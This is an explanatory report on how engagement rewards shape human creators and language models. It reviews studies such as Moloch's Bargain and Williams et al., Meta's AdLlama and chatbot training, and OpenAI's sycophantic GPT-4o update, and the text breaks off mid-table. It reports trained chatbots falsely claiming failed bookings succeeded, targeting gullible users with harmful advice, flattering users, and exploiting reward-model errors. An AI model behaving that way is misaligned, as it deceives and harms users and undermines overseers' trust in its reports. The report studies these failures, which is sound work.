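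In April 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that stolen reposts and clickbait had crowded out real creators. Social Media Today reported that he planned to permanently reduce payments to habitual offenders, such as accounts that put "BREAKING" on every post, but leave their posts up. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that X was penalizing behavior its own program had helped reward.

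In August, X stopped trying to fix its revenue sharing program and replaced it. Ammon News' *X replaces 'misaligned' revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026), a reprint from TechCrunch, quotes X's Allegra Jacchia as saying that the old program "had reached a point where its incentives were misaligned." Popular accounts had complained about earlier reforms, and X's owner, Elon Musk, had reversed some of them.

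The replacement opened to existing members in September 2026. Under the rules in X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, an impression now counts toward pay only if a paying subscriber sees at least half of the post in the main feed, and each person counts once per post. The program excludes copied material, disinformation, posts with a helpful Community Note (a correction written by users), and automated posts, which a later section discusses. Members may not repeatedly ask people to like or reply. In November, X added cash bonuses for videos by invited users (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches new bonus program for video creators*).

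These rules discourage copying, and they weaken the direct reward for a long quarrel under a post because only views in the main feed count. They still permit original insults and explicitly accept commentary, and a post that provokes replies can still earn more if the ranking system then shows it to more people.

No one appears to have published an estimate of how X's payments changed what people posted. Bier's statement and the Nigerian reporting make an effect plausible, but outsiders could not measure it without knowing who joined the program and when. Tech Policy Press points out that platforms do not disclose whom they paid, how much, or for what content. X could estimate the effect by comparing accounts just above and just below its eligibility thresholds.

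People can also make money from engagement without being paid for views. *When Polarization Pays* describes research by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita on TikTok accounts that post political videos. More than 60 had passed the 10,000 followers associated with eligibility for payments. Maldita warns that an account devoted to one politician or cause gathers an audience with similar politics, which the owner can sell to someone who wants to reach it. Changes to the payment formula would matter less to such an owner.

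### Advertisers as a restraint on YouTube

YouTube's payments depend partly on what advertisers will accept. In 2017, in what became known as the "Adpocalypse", major advertisers left the platform because their ads had appeared next to objectionable videos. YouTube responded by moderating more strictly and limiting which videos and channels could earn money. Its current rules allow it to restrict or remove ads on videos that are, for example, shocking or demeaning. In July 2025, it clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos do not qualify for payment.

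A lower rate per view cancels the reward for a larger audience only if the rate is low enough. Suppose ads earn Mara $5 per thousand views on a calm video and $2 on an abusive one. If the calm video gets 3,000 views and the abusive one gets 9,000, she earns $15 from the first and $18 from the second. At $1.50 per thousand, the abusive video would earn $13.50, less than the calm one.

*The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) found that toxic comments on controversial YouTube videos were associated with higher engagement but less monetization. Some creators earned money in many ways despite high toxicity. The study measured toxicity in comments, so a creator could score high because of what viewers wrote. The finding is also a correlation, which could arise because creators who already have sponsors avoid controversy to keep them.

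Creators can also move to a platform with different rules. After the Adpocalypse, creators who used both YouTube and Patreon, where fans pay subscriptions, shifted their efforts to Patreon, and toxicity there increased. Subscriptions free creators from having to please advertisers. What they publish then depends on what their subscribers want, which may be careful reporting or more abuse, so there is little reason to expect subscription income to make content calmer in general.

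### Does the drift depend on the metric?

Facebook rewarded something closer to quality in December 2013 and August 2014, when it gave more exposure to quality content from news publishers and less to uninformative posts. The August change used reading time. If people clicked a link and came straight back, Facebook took this as a sign that the article wasn't what the headline had led them to expect.

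In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) examined how German newspapers responded to two Facebook updates, focusing on posts about substantive political issues. The political viewpoints in each newspaper's posts became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation on the study's measures, so readers who followed a single newspaper on Facebook would have seen a wider range of views. The posts were not necessarily calmer in tone, and because the study measured the combined effect of both updates, we can't tell how much reading time contributed.

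How publishers and writers change their subject matter and political slant seems to depend on what the platform or employer rewards. German newspapers broadened their political coverage when Facebook favored quality. Kenyan writers whose income depended on clicks narrowed theirs. A flat rate per article is also an incentive, since the Kenyan control group, which was paid that way, wrote roughly four times as much as the writers paid by clicks and kept covering local news.

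It is less certain that creators adapt their tone. Of these cases, only the Kenyan experiment shows pay making writers more negative, and it ran in one newsroom during an election crisis. The evidence that creators posted angrier content comes mainly from what publishers and political parties told Facebook. Their account is compatible with the Upworthy results if people click on sad stories in private but comment when they want to argue. Rewarding clicks would then produce gloomier headlines, while rewarding comments would produce more fights. A newsroom could test this by randomly assigning writers to be paid for either clicks or comments.

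## Language models trained on simulated audiences

Researchers can isolate the effect of adaptation more easily in a language model than in a newsroom. They can let an audience choose among a model's posts, train the model on the winners, and compare what the original and trained versions write about the same news. The audience is usually other language models playing readers or customers, because real people cost more and some of the messages could harm them. How well the results apply to people therefore depends on how closely the simulated readers' preferences match those of real people.

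### Training on the votes of 20 readers

El and Zou presented *Moloch's Bargain* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitions that leave everyone worse off. El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both have 8 billion parameters and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. The prompt for social media posts asked for as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts."

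For each training item, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members with different biographies. Each read both messages, wrote its thoughts and voted for one of the messages. The message with more votes won.

The simpler of the two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, minimizes the loss given earlier, averaged over the training items:

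*L*(rejection) = −mean[log π(winner | item)]

The winner here includes the reasoning before the message. Doubling a message's probability lowers its term in the loss by log 2 (about 0.69), however unlikely the message was at first. The margin of victory makes no difference, so a post that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0.

A vote shows which post won but not why. El and Zou therefore devised a method called text feedback, which also trains the model to predict the 20 comments:

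*L*(text) = *L*(rejection) − λ × mean[Σ log π(comment *i* | item, both messages)], for *i* = 1 to 20

Training includes an extra task, predicting readers' reactions, with its weight λ set to 1. If several readers say that a post felt urgent, the model practices predicting that reaction, which may help it write urgent posts.

A majority vote magnifies slight preferences. If each of 20 readers independently has a 60 percent chance of preferring the more dramatic of two posts, that post wins about 81 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The model therefore trains mostly on dramatic posts.

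On the test articles, Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5 percent of its comparisons with the untrained Qwen. Its excess win rate was therefore 7.5 points, measured from the 50 percent that two equally good models would each get. El and Zou call this a 7.5 percent boost in engagement, but every reader had to like exactly one of the two posts, so the total number of likes could not change. The test cannot show whether the trained model would get more likes on a feed where people can scroll past both posts. The excess win rate was 5.4 points for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, and for Llama it was 2.8 points with rejection fine-tuning and 2.4 with text feedback.

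### More invented figures from one model, fewer from the other

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the test messages for four kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, averaged over three runs of each check.

| Check | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
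| Populism in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

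The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen trained with text feedback, whose disinformation rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The same training lowered Llama's rate from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, or from about 80 posts to 57, which was still higher than the trained Qwen's.

El and Zou average the four relative changes in this row and get an increase of 71 percent. Averaging the rates themselves gives 4.7 percent before training and 5.2 percent after, an increase of 11 percent. The results differ so much because averaging relative changes gives the most weight to the model that started with the lowest rate.

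Low starting rates inflate other percentages too. Qwen's 16.3 percent rise in unsafe encouragement amounts to fewer than three posts in 1,024. Misrepresentation increased by at most about five sales pitches in 1,024, which chance could easily produce. El and Zou's standard deviations measure how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied when it checked the messages again, not how much the results would vary if someone trained the models again.

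The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. It reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 percent, and the 14.0 percent rise comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9 percent gain comes from Llama, while the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation and the 12.5 percent rise in populism come from Qwen. In the Llama run that produced the 4.9 percent gain, disinformation rose more than the abstract reports, by 26.2 percent, and populism rose less, by 8.5 percent.

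None of the checks measures moral outrage. The populism check comes closest, because it looks for charged phrases such as "the system is broken," and such language is often used to blame an opponent. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and the trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution." Populism rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points across both models and both training methods. About a quarter of the speeches were already populist before training.

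### What the checks count as harm

This study defines "disinformation" unusually narrowly. GPT-4o flagged a post or speech if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that did not appear in the source text. This check would miss an invented quotation and flag a correct figure that the model had added from memory.

El and Zou illustrate the problem with an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, the post gave the death toll as 80. The model may have rounded, and "at least 78" does not rule out 80, but the article did not support that number.

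Both trained versions in this example cite more figures than the untrained one. More figures create more chances for error, even if the model is no more likely to get each one wrong. If a model gets one figure in 50 wrong, going from one figure per post to three raises the share of posts with an error from 2 percent to about 6 percent. Counting errors per figure would show whether Qwen had become less accurate or was just citing more figures.

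Invented figures can explain only a small part of Qwen's success with simulated readers. Text feedback increased the share of posts with such figures by about 3 percentage points. Even if each of these additional posts won a contest it would otherwise have had a 50% chance of winning, the win rate would rise by only 1.6 of the observed 7.5 points. The readers must have liked mostly other things about the posts. The figures may have accompanied a more vivid or detailed style that the readers preferred.

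For sales, the check flags pitches that recommend, justify or minimize unfair or deceptive business practices. This wording fits a pitch that promotes a scam better than one with a false detail, but El and Zou also use it for false details. In their example, the untrained model didn't say what a watch case was made of. The model trained with text feedback said it was silicone, which the product description did not mention.

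Human evaluators labeled 100 messages to test GPT-4o's verdicts, with ten positive and ten negative examples for each check. (Disinformation counts twice because it applied to both speeches and posts.) GPT-4o agreed with the evaluators on 88. It did worst on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten positive examples. Ten negative examples are too few to measure the rate of false alarms for such a rare behavior. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean posts, it would raise about ten false alarms in 1,024 posts, more than half of the 17 it flagged for the untrained Qwen. But a constant rate of false alarms would affect the trained model equally, so it could not explain the rise from 17 to 49.

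### Models that learn whom to exploit

A social media post looks the same to everyone who sees it, whereas a chatbot can adjust to each user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) studies chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users. These users talk about problems such as gambling, ask for advice on a risky decision, try to book something, or ask for political opinions.

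A language model, usually a copy of Llama 3 8B, rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues used the expected rating as the reward:

reward = Σ *r* × P(*r*), for *r* = 1 to 10

In each round, the sixteenth of conversations with the highest rewards became thumbs-up examples, and the sixteenth with the lowest became thumbs-down examples. Training made replies like those in the first group more probable and replies like those in the second less probable. The updated model then held new conversations for the next round. El and Zou trained their models only once, on messages from the original version. Repeated rounds let a model build on its own successes, like the agent in the earlier best-of-*n* example that kept imitating its winners.

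The chatbot, also a Llama 3 8B, behaved almost entirely safely at first but began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged a chef who had previously overdosed on heroin to take some before an important dinner. It also told users that it had made their reservations when the booking system had failed. Those users could not see the error message, so they rewarded the lie.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then reduced the share of susceptible users in the therapy conversations to 2 percent. The chatbot could read notes about each user's history and personality, which described some users as gullible and others as independent. It learned to give harmful advice to the gullible users and appropriate advice to everyone else. In one comparison, a man wrote that he had yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. The chatbot praised him for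 recognizing the harm when the notes described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance over both of them when the notes described him as gullible.

The way training examples are selected helps explain why 2 percent of users was enough. Only about 6 percent of conversations become thumbs-up examples in each round, so if susceptible users always gave the highest ratings, they would supply nearly a third of these examples.

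The model could also tell which users were susceptible when the notes did not mention gullibility. In follow-up tests in which half of the users were susceptible, it could use arbitrary personality traits, subtle differences in a user's first message, or the user's response to its first reply, though it had slightly more trouble telling users apart in some of these tests.

An AI agent that answers comments or sends private messages could tailor its behavior in the same way. It may not need to do this with public posts, because the ranking system can reach susceptible readers by showing a post to the people most likely to engage with it.

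### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up to 75 percent of the data, but it did improve the model's results on public safety tests. On a toxicity test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.12. A therapy model trained with safety examples scored 0.04, although it still encouraged harmful behavior. The model that exploited only the most susceptible 2 percent of users scored 0.10 without any added safety data. A developer who relied on this test would have considered both trained models safer than the original.

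Filtering the training data worked better, but not in every task. GPT-4o mini read each conversation and vetoed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. With the veto, the booking chatbot stopped lying about completed reservations but learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

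In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that passed. Similarly, if a filter removed openly insulting posts from an agent's training data, the agent might still learn sarcasm and innuendo from the posts that remained.

### Whether simulated readers choose as people do

Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so their experiment shows how training with such users affects a model, but not how common such users are in reality. They argue that a small minority is enough to produce the effect, and that training on real users' reactions to potentially dangerous advice would be expensive and could be unethical.

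El and Zou did not tell their simulated readers to prefer exaggeration, but the readers' biographies were unusual. They came from a collection of character profiles that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with profiles that listed only age, sex, education, income, and whether the person lived in a city or the countryside. The models again learned to win votes, and populism rose in all four combinations of model and training method, by 14 to 25 percent in relative terms. Disinformation in social media posts rose only for Qwen with text feedback, by 77 percent, and fell in the other three cases. Unsafe encouragement also fell in three of the four. The increase in populism therefore seems to depend much less on the choice of readers than the increase in disinformation does.

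Neither audience could check the facts, because readers saw two posts but not the article behind them. A false death toll could lose Qwen votes only if it sounded implausible. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may punish fabrication. On a live platform, someone who had read the article could correct the post. But many readers never open the article, and if the platform ranks posts with more comments higher, a correction in the replies could bring the post more readers.

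The best evidence that the simulated preferences carry over to people comes from sales. El and Zou recruited 40 people, two of whom failed attention checks, to compare pitches by the trained and untrained Llama for 49 products. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. The reported *p*-value of 0.00016 overstates the evidence because it treats the choices as independent, even though each person made about 24. The effect is probably real, but misrepresentation is unlikely to have caused it, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama's pitches for misrepresentation, which would be about one of the 49. The test shows that training on simulated customers can produce pitches that people prefer, but not that people reward false claims, and it included no news posts.

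Real readers also see how many likes a post already has, but El and Zou's simulated readers did not. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, tested how simulated users respond to popularity, crowded feeds and social norms. Their 558 agents all ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and had profiles based on real users of Weibo, a Chinese social network. The agents could read, like, repost or quote posts about the AI company DeepSeek.

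As theories of human attention predict, the agents reacted less often when the feed showed more posts and more often to posts that were already popular. With the shortest feed and no information about norms, the fitted chance of a reaction was about 6 percent for a post with a popularity of zero and 86 percent for a post one unit higher on the study's logarithmic scale.

This looks like an extreme bandwagon effect, but it could also reflect shared taste, because Peng and colleagues did not randomize the counts. Every agent ran the same model, so a post that appealed to one probably appealed to many others, and likes would then predict further likes even if no agent paid attention to the counts. Showing the agents randomly altered counts would separate shared taste from imitation. Peng and colleagues also compared the agents with theories rather than with matched data from people, so the study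 doesn't show whether people would react as strongly.

When the prompt didn't describe what other users do, reposts made up less than 2 percent of these agents' reactions. When it briefly described reposting as typical, reposts made up between 62 and 83 percent, depending on the length of the feed. People follow norms too, but if a simulated audience's reactions change this much with the wording of a prompt, a model trained on them could learn to produce whatever the experimenter's wording happens to favor.

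For some agents, language models will be the actual audience. El and Zou point out that AI assistants may eventually shop for people. Other agents already read the posts on Moltbook, the network for AI agents.

### Missing comparisons and stronger models

El and Zou compare each trained model with its untrained version, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the votes. Training on any 1,024 examples can alter a model's style or weaken its earlier safety training. A better control would be a copy of the model trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair. If that copy also invented more figures, the readers' preferences would not be the cause. Text feedback makes the comparison even harder to interpret because it trains the model on 20 comments per item written by GPT-4o mini. El and Zou suggest that simulated readers may favor the trained model's messages partly because they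 resemble the readers' own style.

Neither study had human writers try to win over the same simulated readers or users. The studies show that models can shift in response to an audience's choices, but not whether they shift further than people would.

Stronger models might copy figures more accurately, or they might be better at working out what an audience wants. Williams and colleagues found harmful behavior in all three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task as unsafe. On social media posts, rejection fine-tuning raised the model's win rate by 1.7 points, but text feedback lowered it by 1.0, even though GPT-4o mini also simulated the readers.

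Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* with a stronger model by late 2026. Two related studies replace the audience with a bargaining partner or a rival bidder. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to maximize its own gains in negotiations where one side knew more than the other. Deception increased, even though the training never rewarded it directly and included a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior. This supports El and Zou's argument that dishonesty can be a byproduct of competition.

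*Evolving Deception* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5, that bid against each other for contracts. The models deceived in more than 84 percent of cases by default. Permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't help it win. In multi-turn contests, strong models that did not use extended reasoning won 80 percent of the time when the prompt didn't mention deception, but 66 percent when it allowed deception and they deceived more. If live audiences also respond worse to exaggeration past some point, an agent that learned well from their reactions would stop near that point, while one that copied its most exaggerated successes could go past it.

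## Language models optimized on real people's clicks, ratings and opinions

Companies with large audiences can train a model on how people responded, instead of using another model to simulate their responses. Meta has used clicks on ads and reactions to chatbot replies, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Other researchers have used survey answers and Upworthy's old headline tests. Most of the people in these cases reacted to text written before the training began.

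### Ads written for clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest rewrites of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore. An ad can carry up to five texts, and Facebook favors the ones that perform best. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate a larger model's rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which was trained on click data.

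Advertisers could already test several texts of their own for the same ad. From these records, the researchers took pairs of ads that differed only in their main text and that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times each. The ad with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) counted as the winner. About 7 million such pairs went into a reward model, which gives each text a score *r*. Training fits the scores to the formula

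P(text 1 wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning.

The reward model picked the winner in only about 57 percent of new pairs. Jung and An's click model did far better on headlines, but they tested it only on pairs with clearly different click rates. Meta's pairs include near ties, and chance decides many of those. If two ads have true click rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent and each gets 2,000 impressions, the better one comes out ahead only about 71 percent of the time. Facebook was also optimizing delivery during these tests, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people.

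The second step was reinforcement learning. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote new versions of ads, the reward model scored them, and training raised the average of

*r*(text) − β × drift − α × length

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the imitation-trained model it started as. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Even with both penalties, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain point while their scores kept rising. The researchers therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments to help choose which version to deploy.

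From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. Click-through rates were about 3.3 percent with AdLlama and 3.1 percent with the imitation model, a relative gain of 6.7 percent (*p* = 0.0296). The standard error implies a range of roughly 1 to 13 percent, and comparing the two groups without statistical adjustments gives a gain of 13 percent, so the effect is fairly clearly positive but its size is uncertain. Because both groups had an AI tool, the trial doesn't show whether either model gets more clicks than the advertisers' own writing.

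Advertisers with AdLlama also made 18.5 percent more variations, though no more ads. This could explain part of the gain in clicks, since Facebook had more texts to choose from. If text quality is normally distributed, the best of five texts averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four.

Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. They did not report purchases in the trial, or whether the ads became less accurate or more like clickbait. They knew accuracy could suffer, since they mention that the larger model's rewrites contained more invented details than those by human contractors. The claim that AdLlama substantially improved advertisers' return on investment therefore depends on an assumption about what people did after clicking. Suppose that 5 percent of the people who click on an ad normally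 buy something. If AdLlama's texts brought in 6.7 percent more clicks but only 4.7 percent of everyone who clicked bought something, the advertiser would sell about as much as before.

Advertisers had to approve every text, and they have some reason to reject false claims about their own products. Their willingness to use more of AdLlama's suggestions is weak evidence that the texts weren't embarrassing. A program that posts without approval would lack this check.

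The 2025 paper describes AdLlama as the model that powers Text Generation. AdLlama was trained in a single round on old data, and the researchers propose repeating the training, using the results of AI-written ads in each new round. Meta has run repeated rounds of training, but for chatbots.

### Headlines and the word "shocking"

*From What Works to Why It Works* examines how training a model to write headlines changed its wording. The paper uses 23,437 headlines from A/B tests, which Sudhir, of Yale University, identifies as Upworthy's in slides on the work. After standard training on the test results, the model used the word "shocking" in 43.7 percent of its headlines, up from 0.7 percent. It also exaggerated more and used a narrower vocabulary.

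Readers need not have liked the word very much. The study used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on winners and losers without a separate reward model. In theory, complete training changes the odds that a headline has some feature as follows:

new odds = old odds × *e*^(*a*/β)

Here *a* is the advantage that the feature gives a headline, on the same scale as the ad scores above, and β again limits drift. With β at 0.1, a common setting, going from 0.7 to 43.7 percent requires an advantage of 0.47 points, which means headlines with "shocking" would need to win only about 62 percent of their comparisons. The study may have used another setting, but the formula shows how training can turn a moderate preference for a word into very frequent use. A human editor who noticed the same advantage would probably tire of the word long before it appeared in nearly half of the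 headlines. Readers might tire of it too, but Upworthy's records cannot show that because they contain reactions to the site's own mix of headlines.

The study's remedy is to train the model with a list of hypotheses about why headlines work, such as leaving out information to make people curious or putting a protagonist in the story. A reasoning model proposes hypotheses from small batches of test results, and a search keeps the set that most improves the generated headlines. Training with these hypotheses reduced clickbait and exaggeration without penalizing either, and human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines by 38 to 31.5 percent. Penalizing clickbait directly did not improve all of the study's measures at once.

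However, the evaluators judged which headlines they preferred, not which ones readers would click, so the guided headlines could have lost some of the clicks that standard training gained. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) tries to control this trade-off while the model is writing. One guide model favors wording associated with engagement, another discourages clickbait, and the operator sets the weight of each. An operator paid by the click could therefore turn the second guide off. *Clickbait?* (2019) had already used reinforcement learning to produce sensational headlines on purpose, using headlines that drew many comments as its examples of sensationalism.

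*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) reports that Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned models on A/B tests to write email subject lines, which had higher click-through rates than human-written ones. The paper also warns about training on ordinary records when no experiment is available. For example, a model trained on Mara's videos from the week of the food-safety scandal would credit her angry tone with views that the scandal brought in.

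Training a reward model for headlines takes little compute when experimental records are available. Jung and An trained their 8-billion-parameter click model in 43 minutes on a single Apple M5 Max. A version with 0.6 billion parameters still predicted winners better than every leading model they had only prompted. They suggest that such a model could be used to reward a headline writer, but did not test this. Clicks on headlines may also be unusually easy to predict from text. None of their text-only models predicted watch time for short videos much better than chance, so an operator whose platform pays for watch time would learn much less from captions.

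### Hearts for a chatbot

Unlike ads and headlines, which compete for strangers' attention, a chatbot already has its user's attention. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers trained the company's assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined it with two others that scored helpfulness and safety.

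In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the heart score a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent. A weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 percent, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one, and safety scores fell at both, although according to the paper's summary the model kept its helpfulness and safety.

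The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. They also became more likely to end the conversation, because people tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the model repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was still typing. Replies with "bye" had been about twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 points of the 28-point gain. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

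This is the opposite of outrage, and it came from optimizing for a reaction real people gave. People can only express approval with a heart, unlike with a comment. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes scored justified refusals too low.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta used conversations with each version of its model to help train the next, releasing eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025. User behavior was a noisy signal, so the main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped select training examples. In seven-day live tests, seven of the eight versions increased both the share of people who chatted and, by up to 19.4 percent, how much those people chatted.

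The twelfth version overall was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from users, an unusually high rate, but only 43.7 percent of the time on prompts from internal testers. Live engagement per active user then fell by 2.9 percent. Meta took this as a sign that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and it capped the rate at 65 percent for later versions. A live test can catch this kind of failure because engagement drops, but it can't catch a model that raises engagement in ways that are bad for users.

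### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI ran into this second problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release finished on a Friday. OpenAI had changed the model's instructions by Sunday night to limit the damage, and it began restoring the previous version on Monday.

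The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

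The model did well on the standard tests of its abilities and behavior, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also did well in live tests with a small group of users. The live tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they largely measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

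Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about personality, reliability or deception block a release even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

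The episode is a warning for anyone who tunes a posting agent on likes and then uses likes to evaluate the result, although a chatbot that agrees with an angry user is different from an account that posts angry content.

### Training a model to change opinions

An agent's operator may care more about what readers believe than about what they click. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

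The researchers tried two ways of learning from earlier conversations. First, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive ones, which had no clear effect on persuasion (+0.26 points) but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. Second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict opinion change, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. With it, the effect of a small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the much larger GPT-4o.

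The same method added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, so choosing among them makes less difference. This fits the earlier best-of-*n* calculation, in which the shift depends on how much the drafts vary.

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. Asking the models to use information and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply asking them to be persuasive, while asking them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple request. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7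 percent, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had about one inaccurate claim.

False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. A large Llama model told to make up information became even less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect after controlling for the total number of claims. Models that make more claims probably run out of accurate ones. Something similar could explain the extra figures in posts by El and Zou's trained Qwen. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is also not universal, because among models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

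An agent trained to change opinions could behave very differently from one trained to get engagement. Suppose two posts each reach a thousand people. A hundred people read the first post closely and each move 5 points toward its position, for a total of 500 points. The second makes 400 opponents reply angrily and each move 1 point further away, for a total of minus 400. If reading closely counted as much as replying, an engagement count would favor the second post by four to one.

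The participants were also paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through such long, fact-filled discussions in ordinary life. In their study, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so the figures probably overstate how persuasive a post would be. A month after talking to GPT-4o, though, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the initial change in opinion. A platform's dashboard doesn't measure such changes, so an agent's operator would have to survey readers before and after they read its posts.

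### How quickly the feedback returned

| Model | Signal from people | Timing of training | Safeguards | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Clicks on ads | One round on past ads | Drift and length penalties, advertisers' approval | None reported |
| Upworthy headline model | Clicks on headlines | One round on tests from 2013 to 2015 | List of hypotheses, in the improved version | Clickbait, exaggeration, narrow vocabulary |
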